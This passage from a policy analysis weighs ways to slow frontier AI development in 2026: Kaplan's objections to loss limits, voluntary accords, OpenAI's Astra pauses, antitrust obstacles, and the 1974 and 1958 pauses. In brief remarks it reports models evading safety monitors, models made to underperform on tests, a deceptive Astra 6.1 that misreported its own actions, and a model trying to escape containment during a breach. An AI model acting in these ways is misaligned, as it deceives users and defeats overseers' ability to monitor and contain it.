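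### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

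| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum.

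His second objection is that cheating would be easy. He thinks a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial tasks in which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related concern that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train.

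The numbers support the first objection well, but it shows only that the limit is incomplete. Larsen and colleagues accept this. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to reach fully automated AI research through later training alone, but they would still adopt the limit and add others. The third objection is more serious, because a limit that moved research towards a more dangerous method could be worse than no limit. No data yet show how far companies would shift, or how much more dangerous the result would be.

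Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But while a developer can measure loss during pretraining, it can measure finished capability only once the model exists, when it may already be over the limit. A developer could also deliberately make a model do badly on the tests, which is why Lifland and colleagues want some tests to be secret.

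The speed-up from AI is even harder to agree on. Tadepalli notes that METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He puts AI's share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. A limit on this speed-up might therefore require a company to stop by one analyst's estimate but not by another's.

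### Fixed limits or permission to proceed?

Caps and waiting periods apply to every developer regardless of how safe its models are. Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security, so a company with good enough safeguards could continue. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger would also rather block a company's internal use of risky models than limit its research computing.

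Lifland and colleagues agreed in August that a good limit on risk would be ideal. It would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, which a computing cap wouldn't do. It would also let developers advance when they had strong evidence of safety, giving researchers more time to use capable AI for good purposes.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers caps for now, because the alternative requires somebody to judge the risk. Westover's doubt that anyone could make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model applies to such judgments. Official judgments of risk are also subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. An auditor who checks a cap has to decide what counts as capability research, which is difficult, but doesn't have to predict what a new kind of AI will do.

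Even a precise limit on risk can be less strict than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to keep the existential risk they incur below 1% per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would have run a total risk of more than 11%. To enforce the rule, an assessor would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how good the assessments are. If evaluators can reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones, risk-based permission wastes less time than a cap that slows everyone, but if they can't, risk-based permission may let through the models it was meant to stop. Lifland and colleagues suggested starting with the simplest limits and moving towards risk-based permission as assessors improve, which would let a government begin before settling which approach is better. Amodei's five principles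 also include both kinds of rule, so his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is largely about which one to rely on more.

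## What agreements among some developers have achieved

In the second half of 2026, AI developers and their employees publicly backed four plans or promises about slowing or controlling AI. None of the four required any company to slow down. Some companies slowed parts of their work during those months, but mostly because of what they found in their own systems or because the US government intervened.

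| Date | Event | Who took part | Who was missing | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers | Musk | Nothing |
| 12 September | Endorsements of Amodei's essay | Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Meta, China's developers | Nothing on pace, though OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
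| 29 September | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Microsoft, China's developers | Voluntary controls and audits |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google, Meta | General promises with no deadlines |

### The July letter

The employees who signed the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but they didn't ask anyone to start using those tools. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause.

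Many of the signatories have a lot of influence over how fast their companies move. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

The comments they published beside their names show that they had agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

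The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies share a worry, but it does little to show that they would accept any particular limit, since even someone who suspects that pacing is harmful could sign it. Any slowdown at OpenAI is also hard to attribute to the letter, because the company had begun pausing work in response to the July breach.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan that other company leaders endorsed in September has three steps, which Amodei says needn't happen strictly in order:

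1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei divides the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with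 its deterrent, and argues that a country gives up little by going "only somewhat fast" instead of extremely fast.

The endorsements came within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, who had not signed the July letter, replied "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. According to Berkowitz, nothing similar was happening in China.

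That same night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know the essay was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

By December they had partly passed. Anthropic had admitted evaluators, adopted its short waiting period and postponed a training run. OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model. These changes in behaviour are real, and no law required them, but they are small. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's waiting period and postponed run would delay the most dangerous capabilities by weeks at most, and in November the company's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index.

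By December the second step had produced no common limit on pace, and the third had produced very little. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This is less than even the easiest of Amodei's agreements, because it forbids nothing. Days later Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate much because the United States was leading: "Why would I want to do anything?"

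### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The Accord had the strongest participation of the four agreements. Trump signed it, as did senior executives of six companies, including every leading American frontier developer. The companies each promised to build "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".

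None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. He called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. His objection is fair, but the Accord could still help with a later slowdown. If six rivals get used to letting outside auditors in, they will find it easier to check one another's promises about pace, although none of them has yet made such a promise.

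The Accord at least has a public text. In early August, most of the same companies had agreed to another voluntary arrangement that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish that arrangement or say which models it covers. An unpublished agreement can't do much to reassure a competitor who wasn't at the meeting, or a Chinese company wondering whether American companies are holding back.

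The Paris Call brought in governments other than the American one. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no common limit on risk, so a signatory can keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as it likes. The shared alerts may be the useful part, because a company can only respond to a rival's bad test result if it hears about it.

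### When OpenAI did slow down

The clearest case of a frontier developer slowing down in 2026 began before any of the company leaders made their promises. Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

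Separately, on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

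OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs, and a significant number of Astra jobs remained paused. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

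When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, it may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman said OpenAI needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

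Astra's release wasn't delayed for long. By 10 September, less than five weeks after the announcement, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) described Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Astra might not have been ready before late August anyway. The delay to OpenAI's research is harder to estimate. Two weeks without one kind of training probably set research back by less than two weeks, since other research continued, but the largest run was on hold for longer.

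OpenAI used the time to change its product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also hinder some legitimate security work.

At the end of September, OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of its next version, Astra 6.1. Kobie (2026) writes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the new model was more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't always tell people what it had or hadn't done. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But the cancelled release is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to disappoint customers than of the speed of its research.

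No agreement with a rival caused any of these delays. OpenAI was following its own policy and reacting to an embarrassing breach. Anthropic also paused some training jobs around the end of August to improve its security after incidents of its own. OpenAI still released Astra, kept its customers and remained at the frontier, which supports the argument that companies can slow down alone without disaster, at least for a few weeks. But its competitors were dealing with similar incidents at the time, so it may have fallen behind less than a company that paused when its competitors had no such problems.

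Government orders also caused delays, which the companies hadn't agreed to in advance. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could therefore hold back a frontier model in 2026 without a new law, though these orders affected releases and probably did little to slow research.

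### What safety policies say about careless rivals

A company's own safety policy can work like part of an agreement if it depends on what other companies do. Anthropic includes two such promises to delay in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both concern models capable enough to replace, or dramatically speed up, a large team of top researchers in a field such as AI or weapons development:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
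- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for its own models, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case that most worries people. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second promise is also fragile because it requires every relevant competitor to have strong safeguards. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

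Anthropic's third promise is weaker but applies more often. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything meanwhile.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy made allowances for rivals even before the February rewrite. The first version, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its protections if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The February version starts with looser requirements than the earlier versions did, and Anthropic tightens them if other developers are strict or far behind.

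Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes it was easy to get a different impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless.

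Karnofsky is right about the text, but critics have a point about trust. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a problem it expected, before any rival had forced it to. A competitor considering a deal with Anthropic would reasonably ask whether it might do this again. GovAI, though, had always thought a pause unlikely, and would rather companies say honestly what they will do than make promises they won't keep.

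OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a clause more like Anthropic's old one. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

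These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. When its framework required a slowdown in August, OpenAI slowed down instead of using the clause. GovAI had worried in February that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Astra delay is some evidence against this, though it was short and OpenAI was under a lot of public pressure.

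If several companies have conditional clauses, the result depends on where they start, because companies that begin with strict safeguards have no reason to relax them and those that begin with lax ones have no obligation to tighten them. This is the stag hunt again, and reliable evidence about what the others are doing would help most.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

All the companies in the Accord except Musk's had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven AI companies did so in July 2023 and eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

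*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight of these commitments. The average score was 54%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83.3%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

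A company can protect its weights well without saying so, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. But a rival deciding whether to slow down, like the researchers, can rely only on what it can see. The study also identifies vague commitments as a cause. If a commitment doesn't specify what a company must do and by when, nobody can show that the company failed to do it. The Accord and the Paris Call have the same weakness.

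The scores are weak evidence of how well companies would keep a promise to slow down. Publishing a report on a model's limitations takes some staff time, but a company that slows down could lose its lead, and the 2023 commitments included no sacrifice that large. It would be optimistic to expect companies to comply better with a promise that requires them to give up much more.

### Why competition law gets in the way

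Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, regardless of their benefits. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models would restrict what customers can buy and end competition over what AI companies compete on most.

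The companies would reply that the competition is dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition is itself unreasonable. If competition is harmful in some industry, Congress has to change the law.

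Regulators have also taken action against companies over agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology AI companies would hold back might endanger it. A court might well take this difference into account, but executives couldn't be sure of that when signing an agreement.

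Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, while Amodei says some useful coordination is legally challenging. They can both be right, because each company can decide alone to slow down, admit evaluators or cancel a model. Companies can usually also share safety research and develop common tests, as long as they don't use the work as cover for dividing up the market. The legal risk is much greater once they agree on when to train or release models. Even a public offer to slow down if others do might carry some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies merely for inviting rivals to collude.

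Government approval could help to different degrees:

- The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say that it doesn't currently intend to sue. This doesn't stop state governments or private parties from suing, and private parties who win can collect three times their losses.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that keep to its terms gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
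- Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law, or impose the speed limit itself. Companies are free to lobby together for such a law.

An exemption makes an agreement legal but doesn't enforce it. In Gan's model, each company would still gain by breaking a promise to move at the common pace. A mandatory limit deals with both the legal problem and the enforcement problem, so the companies have good reason to want legislation even if they sincerely intend to slow down. American approval also wouldn't protect them in Europe, where regulators apply their own law.

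### The biologists' pause of 1974

The best-known case of scientists agreeing to stop involved *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't naturally have. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with a third kind.

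No law enforced the request, but Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed it. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules, which required stricter containment for riskier experiments and continued to bar a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

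The pause shows that restraint can hold without inspectors or penalties, but several things made it easier. The scientists had defined exactly which experiments to put off, could carry on with the rest of their work, and knew when they would meet to reconsider. They had little to gain from doing the experiments secretly, because scientists benefit by publishing, and colleagues would have noticed a forbidden experiment in a journal. The NIH could also withdraw its money, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate even before the agency had written any rules.

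Compliance became harder when researchers had more to gain. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing other laboratories to clone the insulin gene used a bacterial carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Nicholas Wade reported the violation in *Science* (*Recombinant DNA: NIH Rules Broken in Insulin Gene Project*). The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The danger was probably small, but a few months of serious competition were enough to produce a violation at a respected university.

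AI in 2026 looks more like the insulin race than the research of 1974. A few companies with enormous sums at stake do most of the frontier work, and they publish little of it. Looking back in *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that publicly funded scientists have to work out rules for new technologies with the public early, because it will be too late once corporate scientists dominate the research.

The feared accidents also never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Biologists could justify this through careful experiments in sealed laboratories. AI researchers can also learn a lot from contained models, but July's breach shows that containment can fail because a model, unlike bacteria, is trying to get out.

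### The nuclear testing pause of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. They had no treaty or inspectors, and each stopped on the understanding that the others would. After two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested again for almost three years.

The arrangement weakened over time. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests while the talks continued, and on 30 August 1961 announced that it would resume testing. It carried out the first test in the series two days later.

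The Arms Control Association's counts show what happened before and after the pause:

| Year | Nuclear tests worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |

Countries hurried to conduct nuclear tests before the pause and again after it. From 1959 to 1962 they averaged 63 tests a year, slightly more than in 1957. The pause therefore postponed many tests but may not have prevented many, although testing might have grown even faster without it. Progress could similarly build up during a pause in AI development and be released afterward.

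The side that had prepared for the collapse also gained from it. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI developer could gain in the same way by collecting chips and planning training runs during a pause, which an agreement that restricts only training would allow.

The participants also took advantage of ambiguity about what counted as a test. During the pause, American scientists carried out small, secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, as Thorn and Westervelt describe in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). Their government considered these within the rules. AI companies would face many more borderline cases, since ordinary engineering can also make a model more capable.

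Even so, the pause partly succeeded. For almost three years, three rival powers gave up tests that each thought important to its security, with only the expectation that the others would do the same to hold them to it. They also kept negotiating, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground. They had argued for years about inspections to detect underground tests, which were the hardest to check, and they reached agreement by leaving those tests out of the ban.

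This option is less promising for AI. Countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can tell from a distance whether a data centre is serving customers or training a more capable model. The three governments also controlled their own bomb programmes, while the American government would have to restrain private companies. A country that cheated on the testing pause gained a better bomb, but its rivals still had plenty of their own. If AI speeds up its own development, a developer that cheats for a few months could gain a lead that keeps growing, so its rivals would have to discover the cheating much sooner than the Americans did in 1961.
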